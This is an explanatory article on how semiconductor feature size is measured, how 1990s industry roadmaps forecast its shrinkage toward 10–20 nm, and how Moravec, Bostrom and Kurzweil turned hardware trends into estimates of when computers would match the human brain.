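# Semiconductor feature size and the 10–20 nm target: forecasts since the 1990s, what happened, and what it meant for machine intelligence timelines

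## What feature size measures and why it matters for computing power

Feature size is the size of the smallest structures that a factory can make on a silicon chip, measured in micrometres (µm, millionths of a metre) or nanometres (nm, thousandths of a µm). Smaller features let a manufacturer fit more transistors into the same area, and for several decades they also made each transistor faster and reduced its power use. Since 1992 the industry has published joint forecasts, called roadmaps, of how quickly features would shrink. Writers on machine intelligence used such forecasts to estimate when a computer would match the processing power of a human brain.

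Circuits of 10–20 nm are a useful milestone for checking those forecasts. One nanometre is about the width of five silicon atoms, so a line in this range is about 50 to 100 atoms across. But "a 15 nm circuit" can refer to several different distances on a chip, which did not all shrink at the same pace. Here, the 10–20 nm target means volume production of chips with a half-pitch in that range. Half-pitch, the measure used in the roadmaps, is half the distance from one line to the next in the tightest repeated pattern on the chip.

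### Transistors and how factories print them

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. The usual kind in digital chips is the MOSFET (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor). It has two terminals in the silicon, the source and the drain, with a short channel between them. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin insulating layer. A voltage on the gate lets current flow from source to drain, and removing the voltage stops nearly all of it. A few of these switches can perform a basic logic operation, and a processor contains millions or billions of them.

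Spencer and Seitz (1997), in *Engines of Progress*, describe a chip as its designer sees it, from above. The transistors are at the bottom, wherever a gate wire crosses a strip of treated silicon, and the metal layers above them are wiring. Designers draw a pattern for each layer, and the drawings become masks, which work somewhat like photographic negatives. The factory coats a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive film, called the resist, and projects the mask's pattern onto it. After developing the film, workers etch or treat the silicon it leaves bare, then repeat the process for the next layer.

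The light used to print a chip limits how close together its lines can be. According to *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019), the smallest line-to-line distance that a machine can resolve in one exposure is 0.5λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, expresses how wide a cone of light the optics accept. The best machines using 193 nm light have an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nm, or a half-pitch of 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use 13.5 nm light and started with an NA of 0.33, which gives a half-pitch of about 10 nm. Factories can print below this limit by splitting a dense pattern across several exposures, which adds steps.

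The limit applies to the spacing of lines. A single line can be much thinner, because a factory can print it wide and then trim it.

### Half-pitch, gate length and node names

In a row of parallel wires, each 15 nm wide and separated by 15 nm gaps, the distance from the left edge of one wire to the left edge of the next is 30 nm. That distance is the pitch, and the half-pitch is 15 nm. About 33 wires fit into a micrometre. Trimming each wire to 10 nm without moving it widens the gaps to 20 nm but leaves the pitch at 30 nm, so a micrometre still holds about 33 wires.

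Half-pitch is therefore the better guide to how much fits on a chip. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), part of the international roadmap, defines each generation by the smallest metal half-pitch on any product, which at the time was found in DRAM, the main memory of computers. The roadmap gives the area of one memory cell as *A* × *f*², where *f* is the half-pitch and *A* is a number that depends on the cell's design. For 1999, *f* is 180 nm and *A* is 8, so a cell occupies 0.26 µm². A one-gigabit chip built from such cells, with its supporting circuitry, would cover 397 mm².

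Gate length is the length of the gate along the path from source to drain. It matters for speed, since charge crosses a shorter channel sooner. The printed gate length is the length as patterned in the resist, and the physical gate length is what remains in the finished transistor. The 2003 roadmap forecast all of these side by side, and the dates for 20 nm lie far apart:

| Measure | Size in 2003 | First listed year at 20 nm or below |
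|---|---|---|
| Physical gate length, processors | 45 nm | 2009 |
| Printed gate length, processors | 65 nm | 2012 |
| Half-pitch, DRAM | 100 nm | 2018 |
| Metal half-pitch, processors | 120 nm | none (21 nm in 2018) |

The first and third rows give dates for "20 nm" that are nine years apart, though both come from the same document.

Contacted gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates with room for an electrical contact between them. It is the sum of the gate length, the contact width and the widths of two insulating spacers, according to SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling*, so shortening the gate reduces only one part of the pitch. The IRDS, which succeeded the ITRS, projected in *More Moore* (2020) that gate pitch would stop shrinking at about 38 nm, with a 12 nm channel and a 14 nm contact, leaving 6 nm for each spacer. Multiplying gate pitch by metal pitch gives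 a fair estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy.

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "7 nm". Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that gate length and half-pitch were roughly equal until the mid-1990s, and that the node took its number from them. The name no longer matches any measured feature. EDACafe (2020) reported that the "5 nm" generation counts as 18 nm under the roadmap's rule.

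### Why each generation shrinks by 0.7

Each new generation usually multiplies lengths by about 0.7. A rectangle whose sides both shrink to 0.7 of their former length keeps 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its area, so about twice as many fit into the same space. The factor that exactly doubles the density is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Two steps halve the length and quadruple the density. Repeated steps, with some rounding, produce the sequence 250, 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32, 22 and 16 nm.

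The time that one step takes is the node cycle. If a cycle lasts *T* years, lengths halve in 2*T* years, and the ITRS formula for the yearly change follows directly:

yearly change = (0.5)^(1/(2*T*)) − 1

Feature size shrinks by 10.9% a year on a three-year cycle (0.5^(1/6) = 0.891) and by 15.9% a year on a two-year cycle (0.5^(1/4) = 0.841).

The difference between the two rates compounds over time. Leading DRAM makers were producing at a half-pitch of 350 nm in 1995, and reaching 20 nm from there takes a little over four halvings. That would take until about 2020 at six years per halving, or until the second half of 2011 at four. Much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from assuming different cycle lengths.

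### Dennard scaling

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the method that long kept smaller transistors from overheating, which would have limited their usefulness. The method shrinks every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of its insulator, and lowers the voltage by the same factor. It also raises the concentration of the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. Because voltage and distance fall together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and so does the speed of the charges moving through it.

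For a shrink of 0.7, the rest is arithmetic:

| Quantity | New value relative to old | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 0.7 | chosen |
| Voltage | 0.7 | chosen |
| Current | 0.7 | follows from the transistor equations |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | 0.7 | area falls to 0.49, insulator thins to 0.7 |
| Switching delay | 0.7 | voltage × capacitance ÷ current |
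| Power per transistor | 0.49 | voltage × current |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.7 |
| Power per area | 1 | 0.49 ÷ 0.49 |

A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them about 1.4 times as fast while drawing the same total power. The energy per switching event falls to 0.7³, or about a third, of its previous value.

Dennard and colleagues tested the scaling rules by building transistors with gate insulators 100 nm and 20 nm thick, a fivefold reduction, and comparing how current varied with voltage. When they rescaled the axes by five, the two sets of curves nearly coincided, though they thought the exact match in current was partly luck. They also found properties that do not scale. The voltage swing needed to turn a transistor fully off stays the same however small the device, so a transistor at a lower voltage leaks more. Thinner wires have more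 resistance, and signals on long wires don't travel faster after the shrink.

Manufacturers never followed the scaling rules exactly. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 V through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so each generation of chips ran hotter than the last. Leakage ended regular voltage cuts in the early 2000s.

### Moore's law, speed and price-performance

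Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, calls it a statement about economics. At any given time, the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components per chip, and that number kept doubling. In 1965 Moore extrapolated a doubling every year, from about 60 components to 60,000 in a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

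Shrinking was only one source of the growth. Moore attributed a little more than half of the first decade's growth to larger chips and finer dimensions together, and the rest to "cleverness", mainly squeezing out wasted space. The *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* finds that in the decade before 2019, pitch shrank to 0.8 times its previous value every two years, enough for 56% more transistors per area. But the density of logic transistors nearly doubled every two years, thanks to new transistor shapes and tighter layouts. Moore's law can therefore hold for a while after shrinking has slowed.

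As Spencer and Seitz point out, density improves with the square of the shrink, but speed improves only in proportion to it. Speed also depends on power. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) treats constant heat per area as necessary but not sufficient for decades of Moore's law. Clock speed can stall while density keeps rising. The 2020 IRDS forecast projected that processor clocks would rise only from 3.1 GHz to 3.5 GHz by 2025, while the area of a given circuit would still fall by 20% per generation. The industry itself blurred the distinction between density and speed. The glossary of the 2003 roadmap defines Moore's law as a doubling of functions per chip every 1.5 to 2 years, then attributes to Moore the same rate for processor performance.

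Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. It depends on density, speed and cost. If a square millimetre of finished silicon costs the same after one ideal Dennard step, and software can use all the new transistors, the same money buys 2 (density) × 1.4 (speed) = 2.8 times as many operations per second. Without the gain in speed, it buys twice as many.

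Prices also include things that do not shrink, such as the package around a chip. Spencer and Seitz report that in 1995 a chip with ten million transistors cost roughly $10 and its package cost between $5 and $35. Even so, they cite a 200,000-fold fall in the cost of processing power over 30 years, which is a halving every 1.7 years. The roadmap's target was for the cost of each transistor or bit to fall by 29% a year, a halving every two years, not counting gains in speed.

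Brain-equivalent computing means enough operations per second to do what a human brain does. Forecasting when it will arrive requires an estimate of price-performance or of the size of the largest affordable machine. Half-pitch affects such a forecast only through assumptions about speed, cost and how well programs use many transistors at once, so a forecaster can be right about half-pitch and wrong about computing power, or the reverse.

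### What counts as arrival

Even with an agreed measure, the date a feature size was reached depends on what counts as reaching it, such as a working laboratory device or commercial production. Dennard and colleagues had working transistors with 0.5 µm channels in 1974, when a typical commercial device had a channel of about 5 µm. In 1995, most leading manufacturers were using 0.35 µm technology. A single laboratory device shows that the physics works, but it is little evidence of whether a factory can make billions of them at an acceptable price.

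The ITRS glossary separates three stages for a product. Demonstration is the year a leading manufacturer shows a working sample, typically at a conference. Introduction is the year the manufacturer sends key customers fewer than a thousand engineering samples. Production begins when one company ships at least 10,000 units a month, made with tools and processes that have passed customers' qualification tests, and a second company follows within three months. Requiring a second company keeps one firm's early lead from setting the date for the whole industry. These stages can be years apart. The one-gigabit DRAM chip was demonstrated in 1997 and introduced in 1999, with a production target of 2003.

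Small changes in the rule for dating a generation also change the recorded dates. The 2003 edition explicitly required customer qualification, and new data from DRAM makers on that basis put the 250, 180 and 130 nm generations in 1998, 2000 and 2002, each a year later than in the 2001 edition. The mid-1990s roadmap that Spencer and Seitz reproduce uses a looser rule, the year of first DRAM shipment, so comparisons with later dates have to allow for the difference.

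### One chip, measured two ways

Whether Intel's Meteor Lake processor meets the 10–20 nm target depends on which feature is measured. The timeline in Futurum Group's *How Intel 18A-P Transistor Breakthroughs Shape CPU Design for Diamond Rapids* (2026) lists it as the 2023 product of the Intel 4 manufacturing technology. *Intel 4 CMOS Technology Featuring Advanced FinFET Transistors* gives that technology a minimum metal pitch of 30 nm and a gate pitch of 50 nm. Half the metal pitch is 15 nm, which is within the target range, but half the gate pitch is 25 nm, which is above it.

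Newer chips are barely closer to the 10–20 nm target. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports a gate pitch of around 48 nm for the "2 nm" class of 2026, which gives a half-pitch of about 24 nm.

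## What the chip industry forecast, 1992 to 1997

The US chip industry produced three joint forecasts of feature size between 1992 and 1997. Each looked about 15 years ahead, and the last one ended at a half-pitch of 50 nm in 2012. None reached 20 nm, so dating the 10–20 nm target requires extrapolating the rate of shrinkage they predicted.

### Who wrote the roadmaps

The roadmaps grew out of a government plan that chipmakers thought too ambitious. In 1988 Congress created a National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors to devise a national strategy for the industry. In April 1991 the committee co-sponsored a workshop where nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government worked out how to make a one-gigabit memory chip with 0.12 µm features by 2000 (Spencer and Seidel 2004, *International Technology Roadmaps*). This was about one generation ahead of the forecasts of the time.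 Chipmakers generally believed they could speed up the technology, but doubted that doing so would be profitable.

The committee then asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, to take over the work. Gordon Moore, then chairman of Intel, led the association's technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas. Eleven working groups, each covering a field such as lithography or wiring, brought drafts of their parts and alternated between joint and separate sessions until they agreed. Their roadmap put 0.12 µm in 2004, four years later than the 1991 plan had. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments recalled the first edition as a "pretty rushed job" in the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004). He said it was partly a response to the government, which had asked what research the industry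 needed most urgently.

Eight working groups had settled most questions for the 1994 edition before almost 300 people met for one day in Boulder, Colorado. The third edition, *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 1997), returned to eleven groups, and four teams worked on its summary table.

### Targets and predictions

The dates in the roadmaps were requirements as well as forecasts. The Semiconductor Industry Association described the 1997 edition as a 15-year projection of the chip technology required to keep cost and performance improving at their historical rate. The working groups produced the numbers by extending past trends. In 1994 the coordinating committee assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years, with complexity growing fourfold every three years. According to Spencer and Seidel, many experts challenged this assumption,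 but the participants could not agree on how progress would slow, so the committee kept it.

For the later years, the working groups often set dates for requirements that nobody knew how to meet. The 1997 tables mark these requirements in red, and the foreword describes the amount of red as a particular concern. At 100 nm and below, many areas of technology had no known solution.

The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that leading companies also tried to beat the roadmap's dates to stay among the leaders. It therefore expected many parts of the roadmap to be obsolete within two to three years, and regarded this as a measure of success. US agencies used the roadmap to set research priorities, and SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers and the government, adopted it as its strategic plan. A published date could thus attract the funding and equipment needed to meet it, so the tables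 are better evidence of what a coordinated industry was trying to do than of what physics would allow.

### The three tables

| Feature size | 1992 edition | 1994 edition | 1997 edition | Processor gate length in the same year (1997 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nm | 1992 | – | – | – |
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1995 | – | – |
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1998 | 1997 | 200 nm |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 2001 | 1999 | 140 nm |
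| 150 nm | – | – | 2001 | 120 nm |
| 130 nm (120 nm in the 1992 edition) | 2004 | 2004 | 2003 | 100 nm |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2007 | 2006 | 70 nm |
| 70 nm | – | 2010 | 2009 | 50 nm |
| 50 nm | – | – | 2012 | 35 nm |

The editions define their dates and feature sizes slightly differently. The 1992 dates refer to the start of production, the 1994 dates to the first shipment of a DRAM chip, and the 1997 dates to the first shipment from a factory whose volume exceeds 10,000 units. The first two editions list a single "feature size", while the third lists DRAM half-pitch and processor gate length separately.

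By 1997 the industry was shipping chips with a half-pitch of 250 nm, a year ahead of its own schedule, and the new edition moved the date for 180 nm two years earlier. The association noted that leading companies were shortening the node cycle from three years to about two, but it did not expect this to last. In the 1997 table, the step from 180 to 130 nm, a reduction to about 0.7 times the size, takes four years, with an extra generation at 150 nm in between. From 100 nm onward, new generations come every three years, because nobody knew which printing method would replace the existing one.

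The forecast long-run pace barely changed between editions. In all three, feature size falls to one fifth over 15 years: from 500 to 100 nm, from 350 to 70 nm, and from 250 to 50 nm.

The 1997 edition also forecast that between 1997 and 2012, the number of transistors on a newly introduced processor would rise from 11 million to 1.4 billion, and the cost per transistor would fall from 3,000 millionths of a cent to 49 millionths. The fastest local clock on a chip would rise from 750 MHz to 10 GHz, but a clock signal that had to cross the whole chip would reach only 3 GHz because long wires delay it.

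These figures roughly imply that over 15 years transistors would become about 61 times cheaper and 4 to 13 times faster, depending on which clock is used. If programs could use all the transistors, a dollar would buy about 250 to 800 times as many operations per second, doubling every 1.6 to 1.9 years, with much of that gain dependent on clock speed.

### When the same pace would have reached 10–20 nm

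The dates in this part are extrapolations, and none of the roadmaps contains them. The 1994 edition ends at 70 nm in 2010. With a shrink of 0.7 every three years, the time to reach a smaller size *s* is

years = 3 × ln(*s*/70) / ln(0.7)

This gives 10.5 years to reach 20 nm, in about 2021, and 16.4 years to reach 10 nm, in 2026–27. The 1992 edition gives the same dates because its forecast of 100 nm in 2007 lies on the same line.

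Other publications of the period suggest different rates. *The Limits of Chip Technology* (Lindsay, 1993) reproduced an Intel chart in which feature size shrinks by 13% a year, faster than in the roadmaps. *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, a National Academies appendix from the mid-1990s, forecast a slower decline. Feature size would reach 250 nm around 2000 and continue to halve every six years until it reached 125 nm, which implies about 2006. After that, the rate might slow by up to half, to one halving every 12 years.

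| Starting point | Assumed pace | 20 nm | 10 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 nm in 2010 (1994 edition) | 0.7 every three years | about 2021 | 2026–27 |
| 50 nm in 2012 (1997 edition) | 0.7 every three years | about 2020 | 2025–26 |
| 70 nm in 2010 (1994 edition) | 0.7 every two years | 2017 | 2021 |
| 500 nm in 1992 (1992 edition) | 13% a year (Intel's chart) | 2015 | 2020 |
| 125 nm in 2006 (National Academies) | half every 12 years | about 2038 | about 2050 |

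The forecast dates for 20 nm differ by more than 20 years, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about progress after about 100 nm. The choice of measure also shifts the date, but by less. In the 1997 edition, processor gates reach 35 nm in 2012. If they then shrank to 0.7 times their size every three years, they would reach 20 nm in about 2017.

None of the three roadmaps gave a year for circuits of 10–20 nm, and neither did Moore, Lindsay, Spencer or the National Academies. The National Academies appendix came closest, estimating the shortest channel at which different transistor designs would still work: about 100 nm for an ordinary transistor, 50 nm with a better arrangement of impurities in the silicon, and 25 nm for a transistor with two gates, which nobody yet knew how to manufacture. A thinner gate insulator might allow channels shorter than 25 nm. The appendix concluded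 that "more than 20 years" of shrinking remained, if engineers stayed as inventive as before. But the estimated lengths were for single transistors, and the appendix did not say when factories would make them. By 2001, Doering was saying that the industry hoped to approach 10 nm within the next decade or so.

### The barrier near 100 nm

Many engineers expected serious trouble at around 100 nm. The foreword to the 1997 roadmap warns of a "100 nm barrier" consisting of an unprecedented number of separate technical problems. In May 1997 the Los Angeles Times' *Quantum Leaps* reported that the "smart money" expected silicon to last about four more generations, down to 0.07 µm (70 nm). One researcher told the paper that most people thought this was "basically it". An executive at the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices disagreed and expected Moore's law to hold for much longer.

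One physical problem was electron tunnelling. In quantum mechanics, an electron has some chance of passing through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross, and the chance rises steeply as the barrier gets thinner. The silicon dioxide insulator under a transistor's gate is such a barrier, and Dennard scaling thins it at every step. Lindsay pointed out that Intel's trend would make it about one atom thick by 2010. The National Academies appendix gave 3 nm as the thickness needed to avoid tunnelling, but described 1.5 to 2 nm as tolerable because the leakage would still be small compared with the current a typical circuit draws.

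The 1997 roadmap called for new insulating materials as the insulating layer's thickness approached 2 nm. A material that stores more charge per volt than silicon dioxide at the same thickness can be made thicker and still control the channel equally well, so fewer electrons tunnel through it. Tunnelling was therefore more a limit on silicon dioxide than on transistors in general, provided that somebody found a reliable replacement.

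Random variation was another physical problem, because a transistor's switching voltage depends on the impurity atoms under its gate. Charles Seitz, a chip designer, wrote in the 1997 chapter with Spencer that a transistor of the time had about 10,000 of these atoms, which kept chance differences between transistors to about 1% or less. With only 100 atoms, the differences would be 10 to 20%. Seitz thought designers might have to accept chips with some transistors that didn't work, as power grid operators accept that some part of the grid is always down.

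Several engineers thought that wiring would cause trouble before transistors did. The time a signal needs to travel along a thin wire is roughly

delay = *r* × *c* × *L*²

where *L* is the wire's length, and *r* and *c* are its resistance and capacitance per unit of length. If the width and thickness of the wire both shrink to a tenth, its cross-section falls to a hundredth and *r* rises a hundredfold, while *c* stays about the same. In the National Academies' example, a signal crosses a 1 mm wire in 1 picosecond (a trillionth of a second) with 1 µm technology, a tenth of the time that a transistor takes to switch. With 0.1 µm technology it needs 100 picoseconds, at least ten times the switching time.

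The industry already had a partial remedy in copper, which has less resistance than the aluminium then in use, and in new insulators, which could lower the capacitance between wires. The 1997 roadmap estimated that without new materials, processors would need 14 layers of wiring, up from 6 at 250 nm. Even with them, it forecast that performance would keep improving for only a few generations, after which designers would have to avoid long wires. Wiring therefore threatened the speed of chips more directly than their density, so a chip could meet the half-pitch forecast but miss the clock-speed forecast.

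### Printing below 0.18 µm

Lithography faced both physical and financial limits. Chipmakers had been printing finer lines by using light of shorter wavelengths. The 1997 roadmap forecast that 193 nm light would reach its limits as features approached 100 nm, and reported that no known lens material stayed transparent at much shorter wavelengths. Printing smaller features would require a different kind of machine, and the candidates used EUV light, X-rays, or beams of electrons or ions.

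Spencer and Seidel report that the 1994 lithography group expected the industry to move away from optical methods eventually but had no preferred replacement. According to Spencer and Seitz, the industry had chosen its method for 0.35 and 0.25 µm, but was less sure about 0.18 µm and even less sure about 0.13 µm and below. Each option needed its own masks, light-sensitive films and inspection tools. Spencer put the cost of developing 193 nm lithography alone at nearly $350 million between 1995 and 2001, more than any single company could afford.

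Gordon Moore shared these doubts. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he told lithography specialists, "I have no idea what will happen beyond 0.18 microns." He could not see conventional optics going further, because almost every material absorbs the radiation needed for finer lines. Even at 0.18 µm, the image stays sharp only over a very small depth, so the chip's surface has to be extremely flat, and each layer has to line up more precisely with the one below.

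Moore also admitted that he and some other engineers had once said the same about 1 µm. Doering recalled that when he joined Texas Instruments, features were about 2 µm and engineers expected optical lithography to fail at about 1 µm. It was still in use at about 0.1 µm when he spoke in 2001.

### Design effort and factory cost

The remaining doubts were mainly about money and labour. According to the 1997 roadmap, the number of transistors on leading chips was growing by 58% a year and each designer's output by 21% (Spencer used the rounded figures of 60% and 20%). Dividing 1.58 by 1.21 gives 1.31, so design teams had to grow by about 31% a year, doubling every 2.6 years and growing 14-fold in a decade.

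Teams of more than 250 to 300 people were already becoming hard to manage, and the design group agreed that a crisis was approaching. One remedy was to reuse finished parts of earlier designs, and the roadmap called for reuse to rise from 40% in 1997 to 90% in 2012. Memory chips were less affected than processors because they consist largely of one small cell repeated many times. The design gap therefore cast more doubt on whether companies could use the transistors than on whether factories could print them.

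Factory costs worried Moore most. When Intel started in 1968, a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000, and Moore expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines handled about as many wafers (silicon discs) per hour as the old ones, but each wafer had 16 times the area, so equipment costs per unit of area would have risen about sixtyfold. Transistor density had risen far more, by a factor of about 1,600 between 10 µm and 0.25 µm, so shrinking features still reduced the equipment cost per transistor.

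The difficulty was the size of the initial investment. Factories under construction in 1995 would cost more than $2 billion each, and Moore expected work on the first $3 billion factory to begin by 1998. These costs were rising much faster than the industry's revenue, and revenue could not keep growing at its old rate. If past trends continued, chip sales would rise from 0.1% of world output in 1986 to 1% in about 2005 and 10% in about 2025. Moore did not expect them to get far above 1%, and concluded that progress would be "controlled from financial realities".

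The 1997 roadmap adds a reason why money would get tighter. Chipmakers had cut the cost per function by 25 to 30% a year, partly by reducing the share of faulty chips. That share was now so low that reducing it further would save little, so more of the savings would have to come from shrinking features. The roadmap also notes that large companies had cut back the central laboratories that had done much of the basic research. Spencer considered this a serious threat. He expected the industry to have enough technology for another 5 or perhaps 10 years, and to stall in the first decade of the new century unless someone replaced the lost research.

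### Spencer's predictions

At a symposium whose papers appeared in 1997, Spencer made four predictions, some of them jokes about extrapolation:

1. Growth in chip sales will flatten before 2019. At 20% a year, sales would by then equal the entire US gross domestic product.
2. No physical barrier will prevent the silicon transistor from remaining the industry's main component until 2010.
3. By 2050 a single factory, probably in Korea, will make all the world's silicon chips, because the cost of a factory is growing faster than the industry's revenue.
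4. All the earlier predictions are wrong.

Only the second bears on feature size. Spencer thought transistors would still work well below 0.05 µm and that costs could keep falling for another 25 years. He did not expect the industry to need a major breakthrough for 15 or 20 years. On this view, money and research capacity were more likely than transistor physics to delay the roadmap. In the National Research Council's *Semiconductors* (2002), he similarly judged manufacturing costs as likely as physical limits to slow the industry.

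Spencer used his fourth prediction to make the serious point that the industry usually moved faster than its forecasts, because engineers found ways around each barrier. Others at the symposium gave examples of such barriers. The computer scientist Robert Kahn recalled a report from 10 or 15 years earlier predicting that transistors would stop working at about 0.3 µm. Seitz said that designers had once placed the limit somewhat below 0.25 µm, because of tunnelling and random variation, and now placed it somewhere below 0.1 µm.

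These failed warnings show that engineers often predicted the limit too early, but there could still be a limit. Seitz still expected one at a smaller size. The early arrival of 250 nm chips is also weak evidence about later generations, because the industry had already chosen a way to print 250 nm when it set that date, but was still looking for a way to print 100 nm and below.

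## Feature size in the machine intelligence forecasts of the 1990s

In the second half of the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each estimated when computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Their estimates range from 2004 to about 2030. All three extrapolated the speed or price of computers, and discussed feature size mainly to explain why the trend would last. None of their estimates depended on circuits reaching 10–20 nm by a particular year.

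Their argument has four steps:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of a certain number of operations per second.
2. The computing power of the best machines, or of machines at a given price, doubles at a known rate.
3. Computers will therefore match the brain by a date that anyone can calculate.
4. Software that makes the hardware intelligent will exist by then, or soon afterwards.

The calculation in step 3 is

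years to wait = doubling time × log₂(operations required ÷ operations available)

Because of the logarithm, even a large error in the brain estimate moves the date only moderately. Ten times as many operations means 3.3 more doublings, which take 3.3 years if computing power doubles every 12 months and 5 years if it doubles every 18 months. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, so a 20-year wait based on a 12-month doubling time becomes 30 years if the doubling time is 18 months.

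### How much computing a brain does

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina has about a million output fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. It processes about ten images per second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

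The last multiplication assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per unit of volume as the retina. Anders Sandberg questioned this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) because the retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. Moravec replied that the error could go either way. Evolution may have refined the retina more than average brain tissue because vision is so important, but the retina also has to be thin and transparent, while the rest of the brain does not.

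Sandberg based his own estimate on the cortex. He assumed 10^8 columns of about 100 neurons, with each column connected to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. With 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec did not think signal counts were a good measure of computation, since the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful work.

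Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would lower Moravec's estimate. By Sandberg's count, a brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as a retina, which implies 10^12 to 10^13 operations per second. Sandberg mistakenly concluded from this count that Moravec's figure was too small. Moravec had used both lower figures himself. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he estimated 10^12 in the early 1970s by counting switching operations, and 10^13 in the mid-1980s by scaling up the retina by neuron count. He switched to volume in the 1990s because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

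Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would take about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain could be one thirtieth efficient at chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, and a hundredth or a third might have seemed just as plausible.

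Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from individual neurons:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10^17

The exact product is 2.5 × 10^17. Bostrom expected the true value to be lower because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. Kurzweil also counted connections. In *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), the text of a 1995 speech, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10^16.

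The range from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second partly reflects how much programmers are assumed to know, since using less hardware requires software that is harder to write. Moravec's figure allows only 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. It is enough only if a program imitates what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole, which requires finding out what such groups do. Bostrom added that researchers might learn this only by first building a whole artificial brain, and that first one would need the more powerful hardware.

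### When the hardware would arrive

Moravec asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He saw no reason to use one for work any person could do, because human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people.

Hans Moravec plotted the computing power per dollar of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. It doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He wrote that, at the current rate, computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s.

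By Moravec's figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in a low-end personal computer in 1990, and reaching 100 million MIPS from there requires 26.6 doublings. Those doublings would take until about 2017 at 12 months each, 2030 at 18 months and 2043 at 24 months. For his forecast of the 2020s to hold, growth had to stay faster, on average, than in the 1980s. A return to the pace of the 1950s to 1970s would have delayed the date by about two decades.

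The same sensitivity explains why Moravec's date hardly moved after the mid-1980s. At that time he expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s his target was 10^14 operations per second for $1,000, which required 6.6 more doublings of computing power per dollar. He still arrived at about 2030 because new data showed prices falling faster.

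Bostrom instead asked when the best supercomputer would match the brain. He started from the fastest machine in December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and assumed a doubling time of 12 or 18 months. The three columns of calculated dates in the table apply the formula to his starting point. The 24-month column uses Moore's 1975 rate, which Bostrom did not use.

| Operations per second required | Doublings | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | Bostrom's dates |
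|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2004–2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 | 2015–2024 |

Bostrom's published dates are up to two years later than the strict calculation. He warned that they applied to the world's best experimental machines, and that AI researchers might wait up to ten more years to use anything comparable. He concluded that the hardware would probably exist before 2025, and possibly as early as 2004.

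Kurzweil presented much of his 1995 speech as a history looking back from 2030. He expected a standard personal computer to match the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2020. But he also expected a personal computer of 2010 to do 100,000 MIPS, so speed would have to increase 200,000-fold in the following decade. Doubling every 18 months gives only a hundredfold increase in ten years.

Kurzweil's explanation was that hardware built for neural networks improves faster because it benefits from both denser and faster chips. If density and speed each double every 18 months, their product grows about 10,000-fold in ten years. This growth is still too small by a factor of 20, unless the special hardware of 2010 was already well ahead of the ordinary computer.

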